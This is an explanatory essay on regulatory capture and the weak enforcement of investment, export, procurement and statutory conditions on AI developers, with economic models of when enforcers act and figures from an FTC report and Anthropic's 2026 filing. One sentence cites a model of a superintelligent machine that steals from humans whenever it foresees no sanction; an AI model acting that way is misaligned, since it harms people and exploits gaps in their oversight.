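# Capture and weak enforcement of the conditions that investors and governments place on AI developers

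## What conditions AI developers face and what capture means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) rely on other parties for money, chips, electricity and legal permission, and those parties often set conditions in return. A condition is something a developer must do, or refrain from doing, to get or keep money, computing power, a permit or a contract. An investor may hold back part of its money until the company changes its legal form. A government may require safety tests before a model goes on sale, or a say in who uses an exported chip. Some conditions lapse because nobody checks them, or because the party that set them decides not to enforce them. Companies also sometimes help write the rules that apply to them, or persuade the authority not to apply them. Scholars of regulation call this regulatory capture, and have argued since at least the 1950s about how often it happens.

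### What developers need, and who can ask for something in return

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need the most compute. Compute is the processing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards. During training, the developer performs a vast number of arithmetical operations on text, images and other data, adjusting the model along the way. Engineers measure compute in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), chips or electrical power.

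A frontier developer has to pay for compute before it earns revenue, so it raises outside capital. An investor or lender can pay out that capital in stages and require the developer to pass a test before each one. A handful of companies make advanced chips. A government with authority over one of them can decide which foreign buyers get its chips by granting or refusing an export licence, which is permission to sell a controlled product abroad. Many developers rent capacity in data centres that cloud companies own, and the rental contract can limit price, duration and use. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they supply. A funder is any party that supplies a developer with money or compute, whether an investor, a lender, a cloud company or a public body.

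Permits matter because a new data centre needs land and grid power, and public bodies control access to both. A developer that wants to change its corporate structure may also need state officials not to object, as OpenAI did. A government department that buys an AI system writes terms into the contract, and a developer that rejects them can lose the sale.

| Type of condition | Who sets it | What it typically demands | What can follow a breach |
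|---|---|---|---|
| Investment term | An investor or lender, by contract | A corporate change by a set date, limits on new debt, access to information, a vote on major decisions | The funder withholds the next payment, claims money back, sues, or lets the breach pass |
| Settlement with a state | A state's legal officer, usually in return for not suing or not blocking a transaction | Duties of governance, such as a safety committee or advance notice of changes | The state goes to court or reopens its objection |
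| Statute with a compute threshold | A legislature; an agency or legal officer enforces it | Safety tests, published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Fines or orders to correct the breach |
| Export licence | A national export-control agency | Limits on who may use the chips, where and for what; security and reporting | The agency refuses or withdraws licences, or seeks civil or criminal penalties |
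| Procurement term | The government department that buys | Permitted uses, security standards, rights over data | The department ends the contract or bars the company from later ones |
| Voluntary pledge | The developer, often at a government's invitation | Testing before release, sharing of information, a published safety policy | Usually bad publicity and nothing more |

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is one kind of compute-based condition, meaning a condition in which compute is the trigger, the measure of what is required, or the means of enforcement. Export licences for chips are also compute-based conditions, as is an investment contract under which the funder delivers chips in stages. The voluntary pledge in the table is a borderline case. Strictly, a pledge becomes a condition only when somebody ties money, compute, a permit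 or a contract to it, but governments sometimes accept pledges where they might have legislated.

Few laws yet require developers to test their models. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) identifies the European Union's AI Act as the main exception. It requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. Mehta writes that even under the Act, tools a developer builds purely for its own use remain largely outside formal regulation.

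### Leverage, dependence and conflicts of interest

A condition has force when the party behind it has leverage, the ability to impose a loss on another party by withholding something it needs. The size of that loss depends on the other party's dependence, which is how much it would lose if the relationship ended, given its alternatives. Suppose a developer rents compute worth $10 billion a year to it, and could get capacity worth $9 billion from another supplier at the same price. Its dependence on the first supplier is $1 billion a year plus the cost of moving, far less than the full value of the compute. The supplier must also be free to withhold the compute. If a long contract prevents this, the supplier may have no leverage until the contract ends, even if the developer is very dependent on it.

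The party that sets a condition can also depend on the developer. A cloud company that has built a data centre for a single customer would lose heavily if the relationship ended, so the customer may guess that the company would not carry out a threat to cut it off. A threat is credible if the party making it would still find it worth carrying out after a breach, and economists have formal models of when this is the case. When a threat is not credible, the likely outcome is a waiver, in which the party that set the condition decides not to insist on it.

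A conflict of interest is a stake or second role that gives a person or body a reason to neglect its duty. Owning shares is a familiar example, but an institution's mandate can also create a conflict. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The agency had to both promote drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and make sure that companies drilled safely. Strict enforcement would have slowed production, and Shapiro argues that this deterred the agency from being strict. A government that both buys a developer's models and polices the developer is in a comparable position. Individual officials can have conflicts too. Shapiro points to the "revolving door", the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees, which gives an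 official who hopes for a job at a company a reason to go easy on it.

Firms that profit from a regulation can also come to depend on it, which lets politicians extract campaign contributions and support from them, according to *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, a commentary from the Independent Institute, a US think tank. A close relationship between a company and a government therefore does not alone show which has more power over the other.

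### Accounts of capture

Weak enforcement means that breaches go undetected or unpunished, whatever the cause. One possible cause is regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly acts to turn the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture applies to public rules. An investor's decision to waive a term of its own contract may be unwise, and may result from a conflict of interest, but it is not capture because the right belonged to the investor.

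The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that Stigler treated regulation as a product in a market. Firms try to buy the use of the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, in four forms: subsidies, control over who may enter the industry, rules on substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. They usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, since newcomers would take a share of a subsidy. In return, they offer campaign money, jobs for party members and help in turning out voters. Firms tend to win because they have a lot at stake in rules about their own business, while a single voter has too little at stake to learn about them.

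Stigler wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", but Carrigan and Coglianese think this overstates the case. Businesses often fight costly new rules and lose. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if, as his theory holds, those industries had acquired their regulation as protection from competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, nonetheless applies the argument to AI, and expects large technology companies to promote standards that match their own internal practices and that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. Dickinson opposes most new AI legislation, and bases this forecast about such laws largely on theory and on experience with privacy law.

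Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the research that followed Stigler. In a passage that Dickinson quotes, Dal Bó gives capture a broad meaning, in which special interests affect any form of state intervention, and a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The review also covers the means of influence, including the revolving door, informational lobbying, in which firms supply the facts on which officials decide, and coercive pressure, in which firms threaten officials with harm. The broad meaning is too broad to support an accusation, because it includes every company that persuades a legislator of anything. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, accept industry participation as an important part of making AI policy, and reserve the word capture for cases where industry co-opts the rules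 to put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly still. The turn away from the public interest must be consistent or repeated and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Stigler had in mind regulation that firms wanted, and Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms weaken a rule or its enforcement below what the statute intended or the public interest would recommend. This kind is the most likely to be mistaken for ordinary weak enforcement.

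Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the policy were scrapped or entirely replaced. In the book's conclusion, they say that recent research no longer supports the older view of capture as all or nothing. Finding some capture in an AI law would therefore be a poor argument, on its own, for repealing it.

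### Writing a rule and applying it

Industry can capture the writing of a rule, so that the statute contains an exemption or a generous threshold. It can also capture the rule's application, so that the text stays strict but the agency stops using it. Evidence of the first kind of capture lies in drafts, amendments and lobbying records, and evidence of the second in case files, penalties and decisions not to proceed. It is easy to blame the wrong body. Shapiro observes that an agency that hands out benefits under a defective statute may look captured when it is simply carrying out its mandate.

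Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to find capture when elected politicians loosen a rule than when an agency does so on its own, because voters regularly get to judge the politicians. Dickinson's main example, however, involves a legislature. California hurried to pass its 2018 consumer privacy act to head off a ballot measure, and legislators relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. The act still expanded users' rights, and Dickinson does not allege bad faith, so this would probably be weak capture at most on Carpenter and Moss's scale.

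### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

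Most allegations fail on the last of these. An industry can benefit from a policy by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Stigler, for example, found that US states with shorter railway freight hauls set tighter limits on trucks. He took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, crediting Carpenter, offer another explanation for the same correlation. Thinly populated states have longer hauls because goods must travel further, and they can safely allow heavier trucks because fewer people live along the roads.

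Documents can mislead too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission that regulated railways under the Act would lean further toward the railways' view as it aged. Writers have often cited the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records one interested person's prediction and gives no direct evidence of how the commission behaved.

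They admit that their standard is hard to meet. The closest American case they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, and even there they consider the industry's action and intent hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so difficult to identify. It is even harder to identify for AI, since people disagree in good faith about how much speed to give up for safety.

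Shapiro proposes a looser test. When an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour, he would presume capture and leave the agency or the companies to justify the choices. He reasons that most protective statutes require an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while industry wants the mildest rule it can get, so a long run of industry victories needs explaining. This test can detect capture when nobody left a record of intent, but it can also wrongly label an agency as captured when it agreed with industry on the merits and cannot prove it. The presumption seems a good reason to open an inquiry, but a finding of capture should rest on something closer to Carpenter and Moss's three parts.

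### Other explanations of weak enforcement

At least five causes other than capture can leave a breach unpunished:

- Too few staff. No agency can pursue every technical violation, as Dickinson notes, so each one has to choose. If staffing is the real cause, companies without influence should escape about as often as companies with it.
- No legal power. Mehta reports that neither the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, has a mandate to require AI incident reports or to enforce such a duty. Officials there cannot be soft on an obligation that does not exist.
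- Vague wording. If a statute asks only for "reasonable" safeguards, a government lawyer who advises against a case may simply be right about the odds in court.
- Poor information. An agency may lack specialists, and even good specialists will lack knowledge that stays inside the company, such as how it adjusts a system after release. Dickinson cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office of a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise.
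- An open policy choice. A government may prefer fast development to strict rules and announce as much. Mehta describes such a turn in the United States, where the president revoked a 2023 executive order on AI and put a deregulatory programme in its place.

These explanations don't always rule out capture. Shapiro counts defunding agencies and adding procedures that slow rulemaking among the ways industry gets what it wants, and a vague clause may have come from a lobbyist's draft. A shortage of inspectors can fully explain why an agency missed a breach, but industry may have caused the shortage.

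### Two invented cases

Suppose a statute requires developers above a compute threshold to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and the agency in charge has four inspectors for thirty companies. One company, Alder, reports an incident ninety days late, and nobody at the agency opens the file before the time limit for a penalty runs out. This is weak enforcement, because a breach went unpunished. Even if the statutory deadline stands for the public interest, this is not capture, because the agency has not shifted its policy and Alder did nothing to cause the lapse. It might be capture if records showed that Alder and other developers had lobbied the legislature for years to refuse the agency more inspectors so that nobody would check the deadlines. The inquiry would then move from the agency to the legislature that sets its budget.

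The second agency has two hundred staff, many of them engineers. It concludes that a company, Birch, skipped tests that the law required, and its lawyers draft a penalty. Birch's chief executive calls the head of the agency, and two days later the agency drops the case without giving reasons. This looks much worse, and a lack of staff cannot explain it, but how bad it is depends on what was said in the call and whether it changed the decision. Perhaps Birch had done the tests and sent the records, so there was no breach to punish. Perhaps the head of the agency had decided a week earlier to drop the case because the statute was too vague to win on. Or perhaps the chief executive mentioned that Birch could build its next data centre in another country, which would be leverage, applied as the coercive pressure that Dal Bó describes. A note of the call, dated drafts of the penalty and the agency's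 treatment of companies that never called would help to show which explanation is right.

Even on the worst reading, this is only one case. Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated turn away from the public interest, and Shapiro's presumption also requires a pattern. It is more accurate to call this an improper favour, and also a conflict of interest if the head of the agency was hoping for a job at Birch. If the agency dropped ten cases after similar calls and kept fining the companies that had not called, the allegation of capture would be strong.

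## Theory: when a funder or government will enforce its own condition

Economists usually treat the decision to break a rule as a comparison of gains and losses. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. That expectation depends on the gain, the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. A company can make the same comparison when deciding whether to keep to a condition, and so can the funder or government that set it when deciding whether to punish a breach.

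### The compliance inequality

Suppose a developer gains g from a breach, for instance by releasing a model without the tests it promised. The party that set the condition detects the breach with probability p and, having detected it, enforces the condition with probability e. Enforcement costs the developer F, which could be a fine, a withheld payment or a halt to its work. The developer complies if

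p × e × F ≥ g

Suppose skipping the tests is worth $5 billion to the developer, the chance of detection is one half and the penalty is $40 billion. If the enforcer acts on every detected breach, the expected penalty is $20 billion, so the developer runs the tests. If the enforcer acts on only one detected breach in ten, the expected penalty drops to $2 billion and the breach is profitable. The developer breaks even when e, the probability that the enforcer acts on a detected breach, is 0.25.

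Becker uses a single probability of conviction, which covers both finding the offender and acting on the finding. This inequality gives each step its own probability, p and e, because the two can fail for different reasons. Hiring more inspectors raises p, but it doesn't raise e if the people they report to would rather not act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the undivided version to India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a sanctioned breach costs 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. At a 15 per cent chance of breach and sanction combined, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, and a chance of about 3 per cent would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. It concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That may be right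 for India, but the calculation does not distinguish a regulator that never finds breaches from one that finds them and does nothing.

The inequality also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average result. To such a developer, a 50 per cent chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. A developer that fears ruin would worry more about the second. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and Becker shows that, in his model, this holds only for offenders who like risk.

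### Enforcement is a choice

Police and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs very little. Becker therefore found that a government facing risk-neutral offenders would do best with a tiny probability of conviction and a very high penalty. Spengler explains that the political scientist George Tsebelis challenged this result by replacing Becker's fixed probability of detection with an inspector who looks for offences only when looking is worth the effort.

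If an inspection costs an agency $1 million and catching a breach is worth $5 million to it, the agency breaks even when one company in five is in breach. If the legislature doubles the penalty, companies behave better for a while, inspectors find little, and the agency cuts back on inspections. Breaches then rise until one company in five is in breach again. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reports the same result for two further versions of this game, in which changing the penalty changes police behavior in equilibrium but not the crime rate.

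*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from mainly British studies and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, although less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. Tsebelis's balance also seems to fit frontier AI poorly, because an enforcer deals with a handful of companies and may face one large decision about one breach. But his basic point still applies, that the probability of enforcement depends on what the enforcer stands to gain and lose.

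For a single breach, the enforcer acts if its benefit from acting, B, is at least as large as its own loss, L. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches the same rule in a setting where a superintelligent machine decides whether to buy zinc from humans or steal it. Humans will impose sanctions only if the theft harms them more than imposing sanctions would, and the machine steals when it can see that they won't.

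When an enforcer owns part of the company, its own loss from imposing a penalty (L) often grows with the size of the penalty (F). A harsher penalty can then be less credible.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An investor owns 25 per cent of a developer worth $400 billion and also sells it cloud computing. Their contract requires safety tests before each release and lets the investor halt the developer's work after a breach. A full halt would cost the developer 10 per cent of its value, or $40 billion. The investor would lose $10 billion of that through its shares and another $3 billion in profit on cloud sales, so its total loss, L, would be $13 billion.

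Suppose enforcing the condition is worth $6 billion to the investor, because it avoids some legal and reputational trouble, but ordering a halt would cost the investor $13 billion. The investor will not order the halt. The developer can make the same calculation, so it expects no enforcement (e = 0) and skips the tests.

Now suppose the contract provides for shorter halts, and the lost cloud sales shrink in proportion. As before, skipping the tests is worth $5 billion to the developer, and the chance of detection is one half.

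| Cost of the halt, as a share of the developer's value | Developer's loss | Investor's loss | Does the investor enforce? | Developer's expected loss from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8 billion | $2.6 billion | Yes | $4 billion | Breach |
| 4% | $16 billion | $5.2 billion | Yes | $8 billion | Compliance |
| 10% | $40 billion | $13 billion | No | Nothing | Breach |

A penalty works only if it is large enough to deter the developer and small enough for the investor to carry out. With these numbers, it must be between $10 billion and about $18.5 billion, so the mildest halt is too small to deter and the harshest is not credible. A larger shareholding lowers the upper limit, because more of each penalty falls on the investor. Once the investor owns more than about 52 per cent, no penalty meets both requirements.

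This holds B fixed, which favors the argument. An owner also shares the cost of an accident. If the tests reduced the chance of a $100 billion loss to the developer by 10 percentage points, they would be worth $2.5 billion to a shareholder with a quarter of the company, and more to one with half. A large stake can therefore make an investor stricter about dangers to the company itself, but it gives the investor no such reason to care about harm to outsiders who will never be able to sue.

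A regulator with no stake in the developer loses none of the $13 billion. Suppose bringing a case costs it $50 million in staff and legal fees, and it counts the same $6 billion of benefit on the public's behalf. It would order any of the three halts, and the developer would comply if faced with either of the two larger ones. The 10 per cent halt would therefore secure compliance if the regulator held the power to order it, but not if the investor did.

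But officials do not personally receive the public's $6 billion. They may care more about their budget, their workload and whether a minister is angry with them. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), a simulation in which strategies with higher payoffs spread among regulators, rising enforcement costs push regulators toward inaction. They oversee companies more when oversight brings them larger benefits or when inaction damages their reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a regulator that pays to audit developers, pays again to punish an unsafe one, and receives a reward for catching it. Both papers use models rather than observations of real agencies, and their results depend on the assumed payoffs. Still, they show that having no shares in a developer is not enough to make a regulator act.

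An enforcer can also have a stake without owning shares. The $3 billion in cloud sales would deter a supplier from halting its customer even if it had never invested. This matters for proposals to make cloud companies check on developers for the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which supports such a role, points to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. It calls for rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and for spot checks on the providers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several competing private overseers, and that developers who opt in get protection from some lawsuits. An overseer could lose developers to a more lenient competitor, and Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

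### Money already spent

A funder usually discovers a breach after it has put money in, which changes its calculation of whether to enforce the condition. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank that lends to an entrepreneur without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good project needs one unit of capital and one period to complete, while a poor one needs two of each and pays nothing until then.

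Suppose a unit is $1 billion and a poor project returns $1.5 billion once completed. No bank would knowingly spend $2 billion on it. But after spending the first billion, the bank can either stop and recover nothing or lend another billion and get $1.5 billion back, so it lends. The entrepreneur expects the second loan and therefore applies, but would not have applied to a bank that was sure to stop.

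This is a soft budget constraint. The economist János Kornai used the term for socialist economies, in which firms expected the state to cover their losses and gave little attention to profit. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a budget constraint can be soft without political pressure, since refinancing can be the profitable choice even for a lender that would have liked to commit in advance not to do it. A funder that has paid for half a data centre and then learns that its developer has broken a safety condition faces a similar choice, because stopping would waste the half already built.

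Public funders may be even less willing to enforce their conditions. According to Dewatripont and Maskin, a lender that counts the entrepreneur's benefit as well as its own return will refinance more readily. If finishing the project were worth $0.3 billion to the entrepreneur, such a lender would put in the second billion for any return above $0.7 billion. They add in a note that even the threat of jail may not be very credible if the project can't be finished without the entrepreneur. Governments that rely on the few teams able to train a frontier model could be in this position.

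*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a government cannot credibly promise to let an industry fail after a disaster if the economy or national security depends on it. This produces "charity hazard", the temptation to neglect insurance or precautions because a rescue seems likely. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this applies to AI. A serious accident might turn the public against the industry and bring harsh regulation instead of a bailout. The more likely a developer thinks this is, the less reason it has to count on a rescue.

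### Rival funders, instalments and reputation

Having several funders can make a threat to stop funding more credible. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the original bank's supervision makes the project more valuable. If that bank has run out of capital, the entrepreneur must get the second loan from a new lender, which cannot observe how well the original bank supervised. The new lender asks for a share of the return, so the original bank has less reason to supervise. The completed project might then be worth only $0.9 billion, and nobody will lend $1 billion to finish it. It is also harder to get several lenders to agree on a rescue than to get one to agree. The same discipline makes it harder for good projects that take a long time to pay off to get funding.

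A rival funder that is eager to take over has the opposite effect, because it reduces the penalty for a breach. If another investor would replace the missing money within a week, the penalty is a week's delay plus whatever the new terms cost. Even a credible threat to withhold money may then matter little. Its effect depends on whether the other funders are hesitant partners in the same project or competitors with cash to spare.

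Paying in instalments gives the funder something to withhold, but only if it sets its important conditions early. Suppose the funder of the $2 billion project can pay in small amounts. If a breach occurs after it has paid $400 million, it would have to spend another $1.6 billion to receive $1.5 billion, so it would stop. If the breach occurs after it has paid $600 million, it would have to spend only $1.4 billion more, so it would carry on. The funder therefore can't credibly threaten to stop once it has paid more than a quarter of the money. Instalments work better when each stage produces something valuable on its own, such as a finished building that the funder could rent to another company.

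Reputation can make a costly threat credible, because punishing one company may deter others. In the worked example, ordering the full halt would cost the investor $7 billion more than it would gain. If the investor also held stakes in fourteen other developers, and expected the halt to save it $500 million at each of them, it would break even. In practice there are too few frontier developers for an investor to spread the cost like this, and an investor that plans to sell its shares soon won't care much about the next breach. A regulator that supervises a whole industry for decades has more to gain from being known as strict. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models a game that includes the public, who can see a regulator's reputation and use it to decide whether to trust AI systems.

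### A legislature, an agency and a firm

So far the enforcer has been a single party, but most public conditions involve at least two, because a legislature sets the rule and relies on an agency to find out whether companies obey it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built the standard model of this arrangement, in which Congress oversees an agency that regulates a monopoly.

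The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs, collect a generous payment and keep the difference between the payment and its actual costs, which economists call a rent. The agency investigates and sometimes learns which type of firm it is. It can then show Congress the proof, or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

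A low-cost firm will therefore spend up to the value of its rent to keep the agency silent. It need not pay in cash. Laffont and Tirole list favours such as jobs, campaign money, personal relationships and refraining from public criticism of the agency. A favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1. If secrecy is worth $100 million to the firm and each $1 of benefit costs it $2, it can offer the agency at most $50 million worth of favours. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency $50 million more for proof that the firm has low costs than for a report without proof.

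Since that reward is expensive, Congress also reduces what the firm can gain from secrecy. It gives firms that report high costs a weaker incentive to save money, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pose as one of them. As a result, firms cut costs less and prices are higher, but no one pays bribes. Someone looking for capture in the agency's conduct would find none, even though the possibility of capture had shaped the whole system.

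The model also departs from Stigler's view that the highest bidder wins. An interest group has more power when it wants information hidden, because hiding information is the only service the agency can sell. Consumers who want the information reported have no reason to pay, since the agency already does best by reporting it. The agency also could not extort money from them by threatening to hide the information, because it would earn more by reporting when the time came. The threat would work only if the agency had a reputation for hurting consumers at its own expense.

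For AI, the hidden fact might be that a model failed a safety test. A legislature that follows Laffont and Tirole would reward an agency for reporting failures, or would avoid making too much depend on one agency's report. Two of their assumptions may not hold here. They assume Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. A legislature that mainly wants its national developers to succeed may not reward such reports. They also assume the agency can prove what it finds, but test results for AI systems are often open to dispute, so an agency that wants to keep quiet can honestly say the evidence is unclear.

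### Does a dependent developer obey more?

There is good reason to expect conditions to work better when a developer depends on the party that sets them. Resource dependence theory, from organisation studies, holds that an organisation gives way to whoever controls what it needs. A developer that gets nearly all its compute from one company should therefore comply more readily with that company's conditions than a developer with five suppliers would.

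The inequality supports part of this, since a developer with no alternatives has a higher F. But the funder often depends on the developer too, like the cloud company with a data centre built for one customer, and this lowers e. Deterrence depends on the product of F and e, so even a huge penalty may deter very little if enforcement is very unlikely.

Which side depends more on the other matters particularly when the punishment stops as soon as the developer complies. Suppose the full halt, which would cost the developer $40 billion and the investor $13 billion, is spread over 100 days and ends when the developer runs the missing tests. Each day costs the developer $400 million and the investor $130 million. After 12 or 13 days, the developer has lost more than the $5 billion it was trying to keep, while the investor could last about 46 days before its losses passed $6 billion. If both know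 this, the developer will probably give way early, and the investor will lose far less than $13 billion. If the daily losses were reversed, the investor would give way first. A halt like this gets the tests done late but does little to prevent the breach, because a developer that escapes detection keeps its gain and one that gets caught only has to do what it had promised.

Governments can also be the more dependent side. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models customers who monitor an AI vendor but would find it costly to leave. The higher the cost of switching, the less these customers can do about the problems they find, and the less reason the vendor has to fix them.

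Enforcement also depends on what the funder wants. An investor may include a testing condition to reassure the public while hoping for a quick release. A developer that badly needs the money will take note of that hope, and may skip the tests sooner than an independent company would. I think this is the main weakness of the dependence argument as a reason for optimism about safety. The argument implies that a dependent developer will obey its funder, but the funder may not care about the written condition.

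### Four predictions

Researchers can test the model's predictions against records of real conditions, as they have done for similar ideas in lending, banking and pollution control. The right measure is the share of detected breaches that the enforcer punishes. A low number of penalties proves little, because penalties are also rare when developers believe the threat and comply.

1. Funders enforce commercial conditions more often than safety conditions. A lender that enforces a limit on new debt protects its own money, whereas most of the benefit of a safety test goes to strangers. The fairest comparison is between conditions in the same contract with similar penalties. If funders waived debt limits as readily as safety tests, this prediction would be wrong.
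2. Enforcement falls as the enforcer's own stake rises. This should be clearest for conditions that protect outsiders. For dangers to the developer itself, a large shareholder may be stricter than a small one, for the reason given in the worked example.
3. Precise conditions with automatic penalties hold better than vague ones that leave the penalty to the enforcer. Precision makes a breach easier to prove, and an automatic penalty takes effect unless somebody stops it. The penalty should also be one that the enforcer can bear, and a statutory ceiling on fines, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, may still leave it too small to deter. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the parties can always renegotiate, so an automatic penalty should help most when undoing it requires the consent of several parties or a public explanation.
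4. Enforcers without a stake are stricter than enforcers with one, if they have similar powers, staff and information. A regulator with four inspectors may well punish fewer breaches than an investor with a seat on the board, and that would not count against the prediction. A well-staffed regulator that let similar breaches pass as often as the investor did would count against it, unless the regulator turned out to have a stake of another kind, such as a budget that the developer's allies control.

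## Contracts: what investors require of AI developers

Most contracts between investors and AI developers are confidential. Outsiders know about them from a US government study that used legal powers to obtain company documents, filings that companies publish before selling shares, and what the parties chose to announce. Nearly all the known terms concern money, computing capacity and ownership.

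### Three partnerships with cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on answers and internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024, and on public information up to January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out some passages and often described a contract term without saying whose contract contained it. They did not assess whether any company had broken the law. The commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, with Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissenting in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew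 N. Ferguson*, 2025).

Venture capital firms usually want control in return for their money. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), they normally receive board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Through the board, they can hire and dismiss senior managers, approve the budget and influence a sale of the company.

The cloud companies seem to have accepted less formal control than this. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The FTC staff add that the companies differed in how much they used such rights.

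Investors had stronger rights over products. In at least one partnership, the developer had to offer new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it launched them on its own service, and it could not keep a much better version for its own customers. Several agreements also restricted what a developer could offer to rival cloud companies.

The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' own cloud services, which the FTC staff call circular spending. The report gives these publicly reported figures:

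| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise attached to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had handled its investment and its cloud contract. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

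Another document argues that the spending commitment carried little risk for the cloud company, because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. That would make a threat to cut the developer off more credible. But this argument concerns a developer that cannot pay, and the supplier would much rather keep one that pays its bills but skips a safety test.

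The partnerships also gave the cloud companies a close view of the developers' work. At least one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one agreement let employees of each partner work inside the other. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A funder with this access would be more likely than most regulators to notice a skipped test, which is one reason some people want cloud companies to act as monitors. But the documents show the companies using this access for their own business. One described its partner as a "bridge" to use until its own model could compete, and another valued the insight into how much infrastructure AI would need in future. These funders also competed with the developers they funded, a conflict of interest that financial investors usually don't have.

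Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The staff report is more cautious and lists the cost of changing suppliers among the areas to watch.

### Anthropic's cloud bills in 2026

The sums have grown much larger since then. Before its shares went on sale to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a registration statement, known as an S-1. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the filing, which says Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the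 amended filing of 2 November listed about $895 billion in commitments of all kinds, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months.

A commitment like this makes it expensive to delay a model out of caution. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, it would still owe its suppliers about $17 billion for the quarter, slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ($16.96 billion). A fixed bill gives the developer a reason to put its capacity to profitable use as soon as it can, even if the contracts don't mention release dates.

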